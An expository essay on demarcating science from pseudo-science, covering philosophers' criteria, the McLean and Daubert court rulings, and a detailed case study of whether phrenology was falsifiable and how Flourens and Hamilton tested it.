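Using a list also means deciding how much weight to give each item. Suppose each of Hansson's signs is worth one point, and three points are enough to class a doctrine as pseudo-scientific. A doctrine whose supporters defer to authority and pick untypical examples scores two, so it is not classed as pseudo-scientific. If picking untypical examples is worth two points, the same doctrine scores three and meets the threshold. Ilmari Hirvonen and Janne Karisto have proposed weights of this kind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there seems to be no principled way to set them.

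Lists of the features of good science have the same problem. The philosopher Mario Bunge named ten, including a trained research community and up-to-date mathematics. Bárdos and Tuboly note that if a field needed at least seven of the ten, 176 different combinations would qualify. Damian Fernandez-Beanato suggests setting the pass mark at the lowest score of any field that everyone accepts as a science. This is sensible, but it requires people to recognise some sciences before they have a criterion.

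### Experts, impostors and attitudes

Laudan thought it was enough to say that a doctrine lacks support. Hansson replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that two people can both be wrong and yet have to be corrected in different ways. A palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's will listen to colleagues and probably change her mind, while a creationist who believes that people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus* will typically avoid the crucial counterarguments.

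Hansson therefore keeps the word "pseudo-science" and defines it by reliability. A statement is pseudo-scientific if it meets three conditions. It concerns a subject within the sciences, broadly understood to include history. It is so unreliable that nobody should trust it. And it belongs to a doctrine whose leading supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge available. An error about DNA in an otherwise sound chemistry book is not pseudo-science, because it belongs to no such doctrine, and neither is a correct account of DNA in a creationist book, because it is reliable.

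On this definition, a claim's status depends on what people know at the time, so a respectable theory can later become a pseudo-science. Determining that status also depends on specialists. Hansson complains that the word "demarcation", which comes from the marking of borders, hides this. Anyone can see which side of a marked border a cow is standing on, but judging whether a claim about vaccines is reliable requires some knowledge of vaccines.

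Hansson seems right about expertise, but his definition is less helpful where the experts themselves know little, because "the most reliable knowledge available" can then be very unreliable. A sixteenth-century physician who explained a fever by the humours may have given the best account available, but it may still have been useless to the patient.

Maarten Boudry, who co-edited the volume of replies with Pigliucci, objects that philosophers have no general account of what makes a claim well supported, and so none of what makes a claim unsupported. He proposes studying how people fake support instead. Claims can lack support in countless ways, but there are far fewer ways to make them look supported, and these are similar across fields. Supporters of a weak doctrine may borrow technical words, appeal to authority, complain of persecution, or build in excuses that deflect every criticism.

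These signs are useful to a reader who cannot assess the evidence, but they are not proof. A researcher with a good theory may also use jargon and face real hostility, as Wegener did over continental drift. Somebody also has to check what support a theory has before calling its appearance of support false. People can use Boudry's proposal to decide where to look, but specialists still have to do the checking that Hansson assigns to them.

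Bárdos and Tuboly doubt that science has a single method, and would focus instead on the attitude of the people doing it. They draw on Lee McIntyre, who holds that scientists care about empirical evidence and are willing to change their theories in response to it. This resembles Popper's criterion for conduct, but McIntyre considers the attitude necessary for science, not a complete definition of it.

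Attitudes are hard to establish from outside. Samuel Hahnemann, who founded homeopathy, collected a great deal of data and ran some of the earliest drug trials, while respectable scientists often dismiss results from a rival laboratory. McIntyre therefore looks at the whole community, which can correct members who are stubborn or dishonest. The proposal then depends on whether members actually correct one another, which historians can investigate more easily than what anyone cared about.

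### Creation science on trial

In March 1981 the governor of Arkansas signed Act 590, which required the state's public schools to give "balanced treatment" to creation science and evolution. Parents, teachers' organisations and clergy, including the state's Methodist, Episcopal and Roman Catholic bishops, sued on the grounds that the law violated the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, testified for them and cited Popper on falsifiability.

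Judge William Overton struck down the law on 5 January 1982. In *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education*, Overton (1982) drew on Ruse and other witnesses to list five essential characteristics of science. Science is guided by natural law, explains by reference to natural law, is testable against the world, reaches tentative conclusions, and is falsifiable. He found that creation science did not meet these criteria. The Act's central claim, that the universe was suddenly created from nothing, depended on supernatural intervention and so could not be tested.

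Laudan agreed that creationism did not belong in public schools but attacked this reasoning. The Panda's Thumb's *Laudan, demarcation and the vacuity of Intelligent design* (2006) summarises his objection that creation science is testable, tentative and falsifiable. Creationists claimed, for example, that the earth is only thousands of years old and that a worldwide flood explains its geology. Geologists had tested such claims and found them false. Laudan thought critics should say so instead of calling the claims untestable.

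Laudan was right about the age of the earth, and Overton's own ruling supports him. The astronomer Chandra Wickramasinghe, a witness for the state, testified that "no rational scientist" would believe the earth was less than a million years old. He could hardly have said this if no evidence bore on the question. But Overton was right that creation from nothing is untestable. Like the claim that a designer made the bacterial motor, it rules out no observation. The Act combined testable claims with an untestable one, so no single verdict on its testability could be correct.

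Overton's argument was stronger when he turned to how creationists worked. Applicants to the Creation Research Society had to affirm that the Book of Genesis was historically and scientifically true. Overton wrote that people may approach an inquiry as they like, but cannot call their method scientific if they "start with a conclusion and refuse to change it" whatever the evidence. The claim that the earth is young is falsifiable, but Pigliucci describes how creationists protect it from any contrary evidence by saying that the dating methods are flawed, that the laws of physics have changed, or that God made the earth look old to test people's faith.

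Ruse defended the strategy on legal grounds. The US Constitution forbids a state to establish a religion, but not to teach bad science. If the plaintiffs had argued, as Laudan wished, that creation science was science with very poor evidence, they might have conceded their case.

This answers Laudan as a point about tactics, but it does not make the five characteristics a good definition of science. The outcome did not depend on them either. Under the legal test that Overton applied, the lack of a secular purpose was enough to make a law invalid. Before he discussed the nature of science, he found that Arkansas had passed the Act to advance religion. The letters of Paul Ellwanger, who drafted the model for the Act, were better evidence of that purpose than any philosophical criterion could be. He had written that neither creation nor evolution could qualify as a scientific theory, and had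 advised supporters to keep religion out of their public case.

### Testing as one question among several

The US Supreme Court took up testability eleven years later, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children had been born with serious birth defects, and their families blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. The company pointed out that no published study had found that it caused such defects in people. The families' experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of the published data. The lower courts refused to admit this evidence because the experts' methods were not generally accepted in their field.

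The justices agreed unanimously that general acceptance was no longer the required test, and that judges must screen expert evidence for relevance and reliability. Seven of them also suggested questions for judges to ask. According to *Federal Philosophy of Science*, Justice Harry Blackmun cited Popper and wrote that a key question would ordinarily be whether a theory or technique "can be (and has been) tested". The other questions were whether experts in the field had reviewed and published the work, how often the technique gives wrong results, whether there are standards for using it, and whether it is generally accepted. Blackmun did not intend these questions to be exhaustive, and in a passage quoted by the Manhattan Institute he declined to set out "a definitive checklist or test".

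Blackmun's phrase combines Popper's requirement that a technique *can be* tested with a further requirement that somebody *has* tested it. A technique can meet both requirements without passing the tests. A method for matching bite marks, for example, could be testable, tested and very inaccurate, and a court would discover this only by asking about wrong results. The majority cited both Hempel and Popper, without dwelling on Hempel's criticism of Popper's criterion.

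Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, said he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its falsifiability, and suspected that some judges would not know either. He worried that they would have to become amateur scientists. This is Hansson's point about expertise, and the difficulty is serious, because judges call experts for knowledge they lack themselves. Still, *Daubert* gives judges a more manageable task than Overton had in *McLean*. He had to classify a whole doctrine, while they have to decide whether particular evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear, and several imperfect questions can help with that. In *Daubert* itself, the Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court, which excluded the evidence again in 1995.

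### Why people agree about astrology

Popper and Kuhn disagreed deeply about what makes something a science, yet Kuhn noticed that they counted nearly the same fields as sciences. Hansson raised the broader puzzle that philosophers and scientists almost unanimously reject astrology, homeopathy, dowsing and creationism without agreeing on a criterion.

People who disagree about what makes something a science still agree that some fields, such as astrology, are not sciences, probably in part because those fields have so many faults. Astrologers make predictions that fail, have no way of learning from the failures, discover nothing new, and cannot explain how the planets would shape a person's character. A critic who cares about only one of these faults will still reject astrology.

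Philosophers also choose their criteria to fit the cases. Laudan required a criterion to match the clear examples, and Fernandez-Beanato would use such examples to set the threshold for counting as science. Anyone whose criterion counted astrology as a science would revise it, or add a rule about conduct as Popper did. Most philosophers have never tested a homeopathic remedy, and they agree about homeopathy because they rely on the physicians and chemists who have.

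If this is right, agreement about astrology gives no reason to prefer one criterion to another, since philosophers have made sure that nearly all the criteria exclude it. The criteria give different answers when a doctrine does well in some respects and badly in others. In the 1930s Joseph Banks Rhine and his colleagues studied telepathy with strict experimental procedures and elaborate statistics, and published their results in the usual scientific form. Bárdos and Tuboly observe that this work was scientific by some criteria but not by others, since it lacked the well-defined problems of Kuhn's normal science. Anyone who gave most weight to procedure would have called Rhine a scientist, but those who looked for an established body of results would have hesitated.

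## Could phrenology's readings of character be proved wrong?

The Edinburgh lawyer George Combe wrote in the first sentence of the introduction to *Elements of Phrenology* (1841) that phrenology "does not enable us to predict actions". The disclaimer was still in the tenth edition, published in 1873. A theory of character that doesn't predict what anyone will do seems impossible to refute, but Combe also wrote that anyone who took the trouble to learn how to examine heads could prove or disprove phrenology.

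People who call phrenology irrefutable may mean that its claims were compatible with any combination of head shape and character, in which case critics who collected skulls as counterevidence were wasting their time. Or they may mean that phrenologists explained away the heads that contradicted them, which would make phrenology a falsifiable theory that its followers defended badly.

### Four claims and a map

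Gall's pupil Johann Gaspar Spurzheim brought phrenology to Britain, where Combe took it up. The three men differed over details but relied on the same chain of claims:

- The mind has many distinct faculties, such as caution, pride and a gift for music.
- Each faculty works through its own organ in the brain.
- Other things being equal, a larger organ makes for a stronger faculty.
- The skull follows the brain closely enough for an examiner to judge the organs from outside.

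Combe argued for all four. He noted that talents are uneven, since the singer Madame Catalani had no comparable gift for mathematics, and that a brain wound could worsen a man's temper without affecting his intellect. On size, he argued from bones and muscles, which are stronger when larger. He also reported that in healthy people up to middle age, the skull's outer surface generally departed from the line of the inner surface by no more than an eighth of an inch. Two heads of the same overall size could differ by ten times as much, an inch and a quarter, over a single organ. Anyone could check these figures by cutting open skulls and measuring them with callipers, so the last claim was as falsifiable as any other in anatomy.

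The chain does not say which faculties there are or where their organs lie. For that, phrenologists needed a map. Gall's had 27 faculties, and he thought that people shared nineteen of them with animals:

- *Shared with animals:* the sexual instinct, love of offspring, friendship, courage, the instinct to kill, cunning, the desire for property, pride, vanity, caution, memory for facts, sense of place, memory for people, memory for words, a gift for languages, sense of colour, musical ability, arithmetic and mechanical skill.
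- *Found only in humans:* the ability to compare, metaphysical depth, wit, poetic talent, kindness, mimicry, religious feeling and firmness.

Combe's manual numbers 35 organs, some of them under milder names. The instinct to kill became Destructiveness, and the desire for property became Acquisitiveness.

Gall began with memory for words. Combe recounts that at school Gall kept losing his place in class to boys who learned passages by heart, and that he later recalled they had prominent eyes. At university he picked out the students with prominent eyes and found that they also recited well. Smithsonian magazine's *Facing a Bumpy History* reports that he concluded the organ of verbal memory must lie behind the eyes.

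Gall's picking out students with prominent eyes was a real test, because they could have turned out to recite badly. But in Combe's account, Gall did not check the students with deep-set eyes. If seven in ten students recited well regardless of their eyes, seven in ten of those with prominent eyes would too, and Gall would have found what he expected. Combe admitted that the evidence at this stage was too thin to support a conclusion.

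Gall then searched prisons, schools, courts and a Vienna asylum for people with some remarkable talent or failing. In a popular retelling in the *Virginia Quarterly Review*, he sorted a group of guests into fighters and cowards and found that the fighters' heads were wider between the ears. Comparing two groups was an improvement, but Gall knew which group each man was in when he measured his head.

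### A cautious man with a flat head

Combe knew that comparing one man with another was risky, since their brains might differ in quality as well as size. He thought it safer to compare the organs within one head, because a man's brain generally has the same quality throughout. The larger organs should then belong to the stronger faculties.

The organ of Cautiousness lies towards the back of each side of the head. If a healthy man of thirty-five has a head that is flat there and full everywhere else, the four claims and the map imply that caution should be among his weaker traits. If everyone who knows him names caution as his strongest trait, then at least one of the claims is false, the map is wrong, or somebody has misjudged his head or his character. So phrenology had potential falsifiers. Combe's disclaimer about actions does not remove them, because a phrenologist can state which of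 a man's traits are stronger without predicting what he will do on a particular occasion.

Combe even pointed out a case in which phrenology was unusually open to disproof. Many adults have a hollow in the bone above the nose, called the frontal sinus, which can push the forehead outwards with no brain behind the bulge. A phrenologist could therefore blame the sinus when a bulge there went with a weak faculty, but not when a dent went with a strong one, since a sinus behind a dent would leave even less room for the organ. Combe complained that people overlooked the force of this negative evidence. He meant it as support for phrenology, but critics could also look for counterexamples in such cases.

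According to Popular Science Monthly, a critic named Mr Stone found a skull that was hard for phrenologists to explain. It belonged to a Dr Gregory, who was no criminal, and independent observers checked Stone's measurements. Gregory's organ of Destructiveness was larger than that of every murderer in the collection under discussion. Even allowing for head size, it was larger than William Burke's, who with William Hare had killed sixteen people in Edinburgh and sold their bodies for dissection.

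Combe's manual contains a ready answer to such a case. He wrote that if a man's moral organs are large, they will restrain his propensities throughout his life until the propensities have lost much of their power.

### Other things being equal

The third claim holds only when other things are equal, and Combe listed the things that might not be.

| Circumstance | How it could excuse a bad fit | Could an examiner settle it before learning the person's character? |
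|---|---|---|
| Frontal sinus | The forehead bulges with no brain behind it | Not in a living person |
| Old age | The brain shrinks and the skull does not always follow | Yes, from the person's age |
| Temperament | A "lymphatic" brain is sluggish and a "nervous" one vigorous | Partly, from build, hair and skin |
| Illness | Mania can make a small organ forceful | Often, from a medical history |
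| Exercise | Long practice strengthens a faculty | Partly, from the person's occupation |
| Other organs | Cautiousness restrains Combativeness | Yes, by measuring them, if there is a rule for weighing one against another |
| Quality of the brain | A fine brain does more than a feeble one of the same size | Only from family history, if at all |

None of these assumptions is foolish in itself, since a neglected large engine can also be less powerful than a small one. Popper's rule was that added assumptions should make a theory more testable, and some of Combe's did. He held that a man with soft muscles, fair hair and a sleepy eye has a slow brain. This implies that he will be duller than a thin, pale man with a head of the same size and shape, which could turn out to be false. Combe also claimed, and a music teacher could have checked, that someone with a large organ of Tune and a small organ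 of Time will make much worse music than someone in whom both are merely full.

The clause about exercise was less useful. Combe imagined two men with identical brains, one of whom spends his life in a coal pit while the other makes speeches in Parliament. He wrote that by the age of fifty the speaker's faculties will be far more powerful. Most people would expect this without having heard of phrenology, so it does not test the doctrine. The clause would have been testable if phrenologists had agreed that exercise enlarges an organ, since anyone could then measure a boy's head before and after ten years of violin lessons. Some did believe this, but Peter Mark Roget, the physician who later compiled the thesaurus, reported hearing Spurzheim reject the idea in public. His account is in *Phrenology*, a hostile article in the 1842 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

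Phrenologists' worst excuse for failed readings was that brains differ in quality in hidden ways. Combe thought he had noticed feeble brains in sane members of families with a history of insanity, but he admitted that he knew of no outward sign of this condition. If a phrenologist may infer a feeble brain from a feeble mind, no single dull person with a large head can count as evidence against phrenology.

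### A boy who wanted to go to sea

Roget focused on the clause about other organs. He wrote that phrenologists could solve any problem with "a little adjustment of plus or minus". Habitual indecision might come from a large organ of Cautiousness or a small organ of Firmness. If a man with a large organ of Combativeness never fought anyone, Cautiousness, Conscientiousness, Veneration, Benevolence or Love of Approbation might be holding him back.

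Simple arithmetic supports Roget. Suppose that each of those five restraining organs is large in one head out of three, independently of the others. The chance that none is large is then two-thirds to the fifth power, or about 13 per cent. So even if the skull had nothing to do with character, a phrenologist could follow his own rules and still explain away about 87 out of 100 peaceable men with large Combativeness. A rule fixing how much Cautiousness cancels a given amount of Combativeness would have prevented this.

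Roget's best example comes from the phrenologist Sir George Mackenzie. Spurzheim had attributed the urge to wander to the organ of Locality. Combe told Mackenzie about a young man who longed to go to sea although his organ of Locality was only moderate. To put him off, his friends had sent him up the Baltic in the storms of October and November. He gave in to his friends, but the longing remained. Mackenzie questioned him and learned that he loved ships and that travelling on land would not have satisfied him. He went to look at the rigging in Leith harbour once or twice a day, and he had built a model of a machine that used a ship's motion to work its pumps. Mackenzie concluded that the boy had no urge to wander, and that mechanical talent, firmness, courage and perhaps ambition had combined to make him want to join the navy.

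Roget thought this absurd, but Mackenzie's questions were good ones, because the young man could have answered that he would happily have gone anywhere by coach, and the difficulty would have remained. Mackenzie's mistake was to present the inquiry as an example of how warily to treat "any case brought in opposition". If he had questioned the wanderers with large organs of Locality just as closely, he might have found that some of them had other reasons to travel, such as a fondness for ships or a need to escape their creditors.

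Phrenologists were also selective about whose observations they accepted. The physician James Prichard had asked doctors who ran asylums whether their patients' heads supported phrenology. Jean-Étienne Esquirol, who had supervised thousands of patients in and around Paris and owned a large collection of skulls and casts, told him that experience was entirely against it. A Dr Combe, presumably George's brother Andrew, responded by questioning Esquirol's competence to judge. Yet when Roget had asked about the competence of phrenology's own observers, its advocates had answered that anyone with eyes could see the facts.

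An observer's competence matters, but it should be checked before anyone hears what he saw. An astronomer, for example, may reasonably ignore a report of a new planet from someone who can't focus a telescope. In the 1873 edition of Combe's manual, some organs are labelled "established", meaning that phrenologists who have made observations generally agree about them. That agreement is weak evidence if disagreeing is itself taken to show that someone can't observe.

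### Holmes's definition

In 1859 the American physician and essayist Oliver Wendell Holmes had a fictional professor make these complaints. Finger (2023), in *Holmes's Professor on “Bumpology”*, recounts that the professor repeatedly calls phrenology a pseudo-science, meaning a scheme that accepts every favourable case and ignores every exception. The professor also lists in two columns what a phrenologist says to a client and what he might admit to a pupil. He thinks head readers get their information from the client's clothes and answers.

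Holmes anticipated Popper's complaint about people who see confirmations everywhere, but his charge against phrenologists differed from Popper's charge against Freud and Adler. Popper thought that no behaviour could conflict with Freud's or Adler's theories. Holmes said that phrenologists ignored exceptions, which implies that some cases did conflict with their doctrine. His definition therefore concerns how a doctrine's followers treat the evidence against it.

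Roget accused phrenologists both of being able to explain everything and of collecting the favourable cases and suppressing the rest. These charges are in tension, because somebody who can explain every case has no need to suppress any. Both could still be true of different people, or of one person at different times. Mackenzie explained an unfavourable case at length, while a travelling lecturer who needed to attract an audience may have found it easier to leave such cases out.

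Phrenologists also found it easier over time to excuse wrong readings. Combe had insisted that each organ always performs its own function regardless of its neighbours, so ignorance of some parts of the brain did not matter. By 1860, Clift's *Phrenology*, a reply to a critic in a medical journal, quoted the American phrenologist Fowler's view that there were doubtless other organs still to discover. Chemists said the same about elements, but those who looked for element 72 had some idea of its properties, whereas phrenologists could use an undiscovered organ of unknown size and function to explain anyone's character.

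### Three prisoners and a humorist

Ordinary clients could easily find a reading wrong. *Testing the Truth of Phrenology* (Bittel, 2019) quotes the diary of Phoebe Bradford of Delaware, whose head Orson Fowler examined in 1838. He told her that she had a place for everything, which she called "Quite a mistake", but she thought he had "hit the truth exactly" when he said that she jumped quickly from one topic to another.

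A client's agreement is weak evidence that a reading was accurate. The historian Michael Sokal, whose work Bittel draws on, argues that phrenologists watched how people looked and moved, and pleased them with vague praise. Clients also helped make the readings fit. Jared Kirtland, a physician and naturalist, went through his chart in 1838 and marked most of it true. The phrenologist had called his Destructiveness moderate, and Kirtland agreed, explaining that he hunted animals for specimens but their suffering distressed him. He could also have found something to agree with in "large" or "small."

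Some phrenologists accepted stricter conditions. In 1843 Henry Gibbons, who lectured in New York and Massachusetts, let a committee choose strangers for him to examine on stage with their faces covered, and once he worked blindfolded. He could not see their expressions, but he could still hear the audience, which also judged whether he was right. In Taunton, Massachusetts, in 1840, two clients offered Jonathan Webster a second fee if he examined them again and the new charts matched the old ones. The clients reported that he did so the next day without a single miss. Their test could show that Webster was consistent or had a good memory, but not that his readings were correct.

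The best-known demonstration took place in 1849 at the Tombs, a New York jail. In *An Organ of Murder*, Thompson (2021) recounts that the warden invited Lorenzo Fowler, Orson's brother, to examine three prisoners. The warden kept silent while Fowler felt their heads and wrote down his descriptions. Fowler learned who the prisoners were and the charges against them only afterward, and the match between his descriptions and those charges became a "triumphant success of phrenological truth".

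This was better than most tests because Fowler committed himself in writing before he knew the answer. But he knew that he was describing prisoners, and he could see their faces and clothes. Nobody seems to have said beforehand what would count as a miss. The report came from his associate Nelson Sizer and appeared in a journal the Fowlers published. Three prisoners were also too few. Someone guessing which description belonged to which man would have got all three right one time in six. With six prisoners, the chance would have been one in 720.

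Other people tested phrenologists by hiding who they were. The abolitionist Theodore Weld went to one of the Fowlers posing as an omnibus driver, and Fowler was so struck by the driver's extraordinary head that he kept a copy of the chart. In London, James De Ville examined the writer Harriet Martineau without knowing that she was famous. He told her that timidity had made her life one of constant failure, and her friends burst out laughing. De Ville asked to examine her again, but she refused because by then he knew who she was.

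Mark Twain tested the phrenologist Lorenzo Fowler by having him read his head twice. *Mark Twain's “Small Test”* (Finger, 2023) describes how Twain first visited Fowler's rooms in London in the early 1870s, dressed and behaving like someone unimportant, and Fowler found a cavity where the organ of humour should be. When Twain later returned under his famous name, Fowler found a very large bump in the same place.

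Twain's test was clever because he kept the skull the same and changed only what Fowler knew about its owner. If the story is accurate, at least one reading was badly wrong, whether or not phrenology was true. But the story may not be accurate. *Mark Twain's Phrenological Experiment* (2020) lists three versions: an unfinished novel begun in about 1901, a short letter of 1906 and a comic chapter of Twain's autobiography. He wrote all three about thirty years after the visits, and he meant two of them to be funny.

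Even if the Twain story is accurate, it would not refute the four claims, since a careless examiner can misread a head even when phrenology's map is correct. But it would weaken the evidence for them. Lorenzo Fowler, who found a huge bump on Twain's head once he knew the name, was also the examiner who had succeeded at the Tombs. If his knowledge of a client could change what he felt, then his successes with people he could see and size up are poor support for phrenology.

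### Science in its time

Many historians object to calling phrenology a pseudo-science. Thompson cites Robert Riegel, who wrote in 1933 that it came from "able men using the best scientific methods of their day". She argues that the label is ahistorical in *Mixed Bag #18*, an interview with the psychiatrist Awais Aftab. Gall and Spurzheim had conventional medical training and the respect of other scientists, and the disputes over phrenology in the 1810s and 1820s were partly about what science should be. She credits Roger Cooter's *The Cultural Meaning of Popular Science*, a study of phrenology in nineteenth-century Britain, with making the case for taking it seriously as science. She also thinks the label lets people laugh at phrenology without noticing that they still judge criminals by their looks.

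Contemporary evidence supports her view of phrenology's standing. In 1838 a medical journal's survey, *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals, &c*, named François Broussais, Gabriel Andral, Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud and several other distinguished Paris doctors among phrenology's supporters. Phrenologists also accepted, at least in principle, that evidence should settle whether their claims were true. An early review, also headed *Phrenology*, quotes one as writing that claims about the organs "can be proved or disproved only by observation".

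These facts show that phrenology was part of the scientific life of its day, but not that phrenologists tested it well. Roget published his complaints while Combe was still revising his manual, so they are not hindsight. He asked only that phrenologists count the cases against them as well as those for them, which Gall could have done with his fellow students.

Whether phrenology counts as a pseudo-science also depends on the date. Thompson distinguishes the doctors, lawyers and professors who took up phrenology in America in the 1820s and 1830s from the "practical phrenologists" who read heads for a fee and became its public face in the 1840s. By then, according to *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology*, academics had largely rejected it. It seems fair to say that Gall proposed a scientific theory, that he and Combe tested it badly, and that some later head readers were selling a pseudo-science.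 Historians who object to that word are right about Gall, but it can still be applied to a head reader who kept charging for readings and ignored the ones that were wrong.

### A test the phrenologists could have run

Combe himself rightly wrote that the proper way to test the effect of size was to compare brains that differed in size but were alike in temperament and exercise.

A phrenological society of the 1830s could have turned this into a decisive trial. Its members would choose twenty pairs of healthy men, matching the two men in each pair for age, temperament, occupation and the organs that might interfere. One man in each pair would have a much larger organ of Cautiousness. An examiner would work only from numbered plaster casts, which phrenologists already collected, and write down which man should be more cautious. Friends who knew both men but had not seen the examiner's list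 would also judge which was more cautious. Somebody else would then compare their answers with the examiner's.

If phrenology were false, the lists should agree on about ten of the twenty pairs, and on fifteen or more only about 2 per cent of the time. The society would have to announce the pass mark beforehand and accept the result if the examiner scored below it. He could not blame a failure on hidden differences in the quality of the brain, because these should favour the man with the smaller organ about as often as the man with the larger one.

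Such a trial was possible at the time. The commission that investigated Mesmer in 1784 had already tested treatments without telling its subjects which ones were real. A phrenologist who agreed to the trial would have been defending a falsifiable doctrine and would soon have learned how it fared, while one who insisted on seeing the friends' answers before deciding which organs had interfered would have been defending an unfalsifiable one, even if he used the same map and callipers.

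## Is a refuted doctrine still science? Phrenology and the brain

A phrenologist could argue for years about whether a certain man was cautious. But phrenologists also made claims about brains and skulls, which anatomists could cut, weigh and measure, and many of these claims turned out to be false.

Phrenology's status as a science is harder to decide. It may have been science that turned out to be wrong, like Bohr's theory of the atom. It may have begun as a science and stopped being one when its supporters would not accept results that went against it. Or it may never have been a science, as some of its earliest critics thought.

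### Gall's surest organ

Gall was especially confident that the cerebellum, the finely folded part of the brain beneath the back of the two large hemispheres, was the organ of the sexual instinct. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* (Eling and Finger, 2019) traces this idea to the mid-1790s and describes his evidence. Bulls and stallions have thicker necks than oxen and geldings. A young widow suffered convulsions that ended in sexual ecstasy, and when Gall supported her neck during an attack, he felt a large bulge and great heat there.

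Gall sometimes put this claim to a risky test. On his first visit to one hospital, he heard a madwoman shouting obscenities. He told the attendants to examine her head and declared that he would renounce all his opinions if the back of her skull was not remarkably large. By his account, it was remarkably large. Popper wanted scientists to commit themselves beforehand in this way, but nobody had specified what size would count.

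Gall also claimed that after an animal loses one testicle, the opposite half of its cerebellum wastes away. Anyone who kept livestock could test this by removing one testicle from an animal and later comparing the two halves of its cerebellum.

### Slicing the brain

In 1822, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens began reporting experiments on the brains of living animals. When he cut away the cerebellum in layers, mostly in birds, the animals staggered as if drunk and had trouble standing. W. W. Norton's *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology*, a textbook account, quotes his description of a young dog that fell back when it tried to advance and turned left when it tried to turn right, but still had "all his intellectual faculties, all his senses". Flourens concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement, and later research has supported this conclusion.

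Eling and Finger say that Flourens was studying how nerves produce movement and did not design his experiments to challenge Gall, although the textbook presents them as a deliberate test of Gall's doctrine. An experiment on movement could leave the question of sex open, as Gall noticed. An animal that can't stand won't mate, even if its sexual instinct is intact. Gall asked how Flourens could keep such an animal alive long enough to learn whether it had lost the instinct, and he pointed out that one part of the brain might have two functions.

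This was a sound reply, but Gall also dismissed Flourens's finding as "more a singular idea than a true discovery". He argued that no surgeon can perform exactly the same operation twice, so such experiments could reveal nothing about the special function of the cerebellum. Yet when a man became impotent after an injury to the cerebellum, Gall counted the case as evidence for his own view, although accidental injuries are far less precise than surgery.

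Flourens then turned to the hemispheres, where Gall had placed his other 26 organs. Young, in *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, describes a hen that Flourens kept alive for months after removing both hemispheres. He starved her for up to three days at a time and then held grain under her beak, but she took no notice. When he put sand in her beak, she swallowed it as she would grain. In other animals he removed the hemispheres gradually, and all their mental abilities seemed to weaken together. In *Phrenology Examined* (1846), Flourens concluded that the understanding is "a unit" and has no separate organs.

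Gall had a good answer to this too. He complained that Flourens "mutilates all the organs at once". If the organs lie side by side, a slice across the top of the brain removes a little of each, so a general loss of faculties does not show that they lack separate organs. Gall also objected that hens and pigeons are a poor guide to human beings.

Young thinks Gall was right on both points. Flourens worked mainly with birds, which may have no motor cortex (the part of a mammal's hemispheres that controls movement), but he concluded that the hemispheres do not directly produce movement in any animal. The Italian anatomist Luigi Rolando had reported that stimulating a pig's hemispheres with electricity made its muscles contract. Flourens replied that the current must have spread to lower parts of the brain. His suspicion was reasonable, but it was also an added assumption that protected his theory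 from Rolando's result, and the theory was wrong. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig showed that stimulating particular places on a dog's cortex, the outer layer of the hemispheres, moves particular muscles.

Flourens had a better argument against Gall's organ for the love of offspring, which Gall placed in the rear lobes of the hemispheres. According to Flourens, most mammals and all birds lack these lobes yet care for their young. A phrenologist could reply that another part of the brain produces this love in hens. But Gall had drawn much of his evidence from animals, so he could hardly dismiss animal evidence that contradicted his claims.

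### A thousand brains and a skull full of sand

Flourens's chief British counterpart was William Hamilton, a lawyer who held a chair of history at Edinburgh and later one of logic. Hamilton read papers against phrenology to the Royal Society of Edinburgh in December 1825 and February 1826. The historian John van Wyhe reprints Hamilton's main writings against it in *Hamilton on Phrenology* and suggests that Hamilton attacked phrenology partly to advance his career. This possible motive is a reason to check Hamilton's figures, but it doesn't justify ignoring them.

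Hamilton thought individual heads were worthless as evidence for or against phrenology, since a phrenologist could always use temperament to reconcile a head with a character. He therefore tested general claims about whole groups, such as men and women, in which individual peculiarities should roughly cancel out. He weighed more than a thousand brains from over fifty species. To include people whose brains had decayed, he filled their skulls with fine sand and weighed the sand. He learned how to convert sand weight to brain weight by weighing a hanged convict's brain and then the sand that the man's skull held.

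| What phrenologists claimed | What Hamilton reported |
|---|---|
| Females have a smaller cerebellum than males, in proportion to the rest of the brain | Women's weighed 1/7.6 as much as the rest of the brain, men's 1/8.4 |
| The cerebellum reaches its full proportion only at puberty | Children's reached it at about three |
| Castration makes the cerebellum shrink | It had no such effect |
| Women are more religious, so their skulls rise higher over the organ of Veneration | Women's skulls were much lower |
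| Murderers have large organs of Destructiveness | Theirs were smaller than the average in nearly two hundred ordinary skulls |

These figures on the cerebellum are more direct evidence against Gall than the staggering dog is, because Gall had argued mainly from differences in size. A phrenologist could not reply that absolute size matters more than proportion, since Hamilton found that the cerebellum weighs about the same in both sexes. The phrenologist could still claim that the cerebellum is the organ of sexual instinct if he said that the instinct is as strong in women as in men. But he would then have had to give up the comparison between the sexes, which was one of Gall's main reasons for the claim.

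Hamilton admitted that he was asking his listeners to accept many of these results on his authority, though he said anyone could repeat the observations. He also drew at least one wrong conclusion from them. He thought the cerebellum was the organ of nutrition, because it reaches its full proportion while young animals live on milk.

Hamilton's best argument against phrenology concerned the frontal sinus, the hollow in the bone above the nose. Gall at first taught that the inner and outer walls of the hollow run parallel, so that a bulge in the brain would still show on the forehead. Later he said that many men have no sinus and that women hardly ever have one. Spurzheim claimed at one point that only old people and the chronically insane have one. Hamilton examined several hundred skulls and found a sinus in every one. The smallest sinus belonged to a hundred-year-old woman. Some were more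 than half an inch deep, and he could not tell which ones from the outside of the skull.

Phrenologists had placed about half of their organs behind this hollow in the forehead, and for years they had reported that the bumps there matched people's characters. Hamilton pointed out that many of these bumps showed only the thickness of bone and air. If phrenologists had compared heads with characters properly, they would have noticed that these bumps did not match. Since they always found a match, he concluded that their method would have produced one anywhere. He called phrenology "a mere leaden rule, which bends to whatever it is applied". Mayo would say that phrenologists had never severely tested their claims about the forehead.

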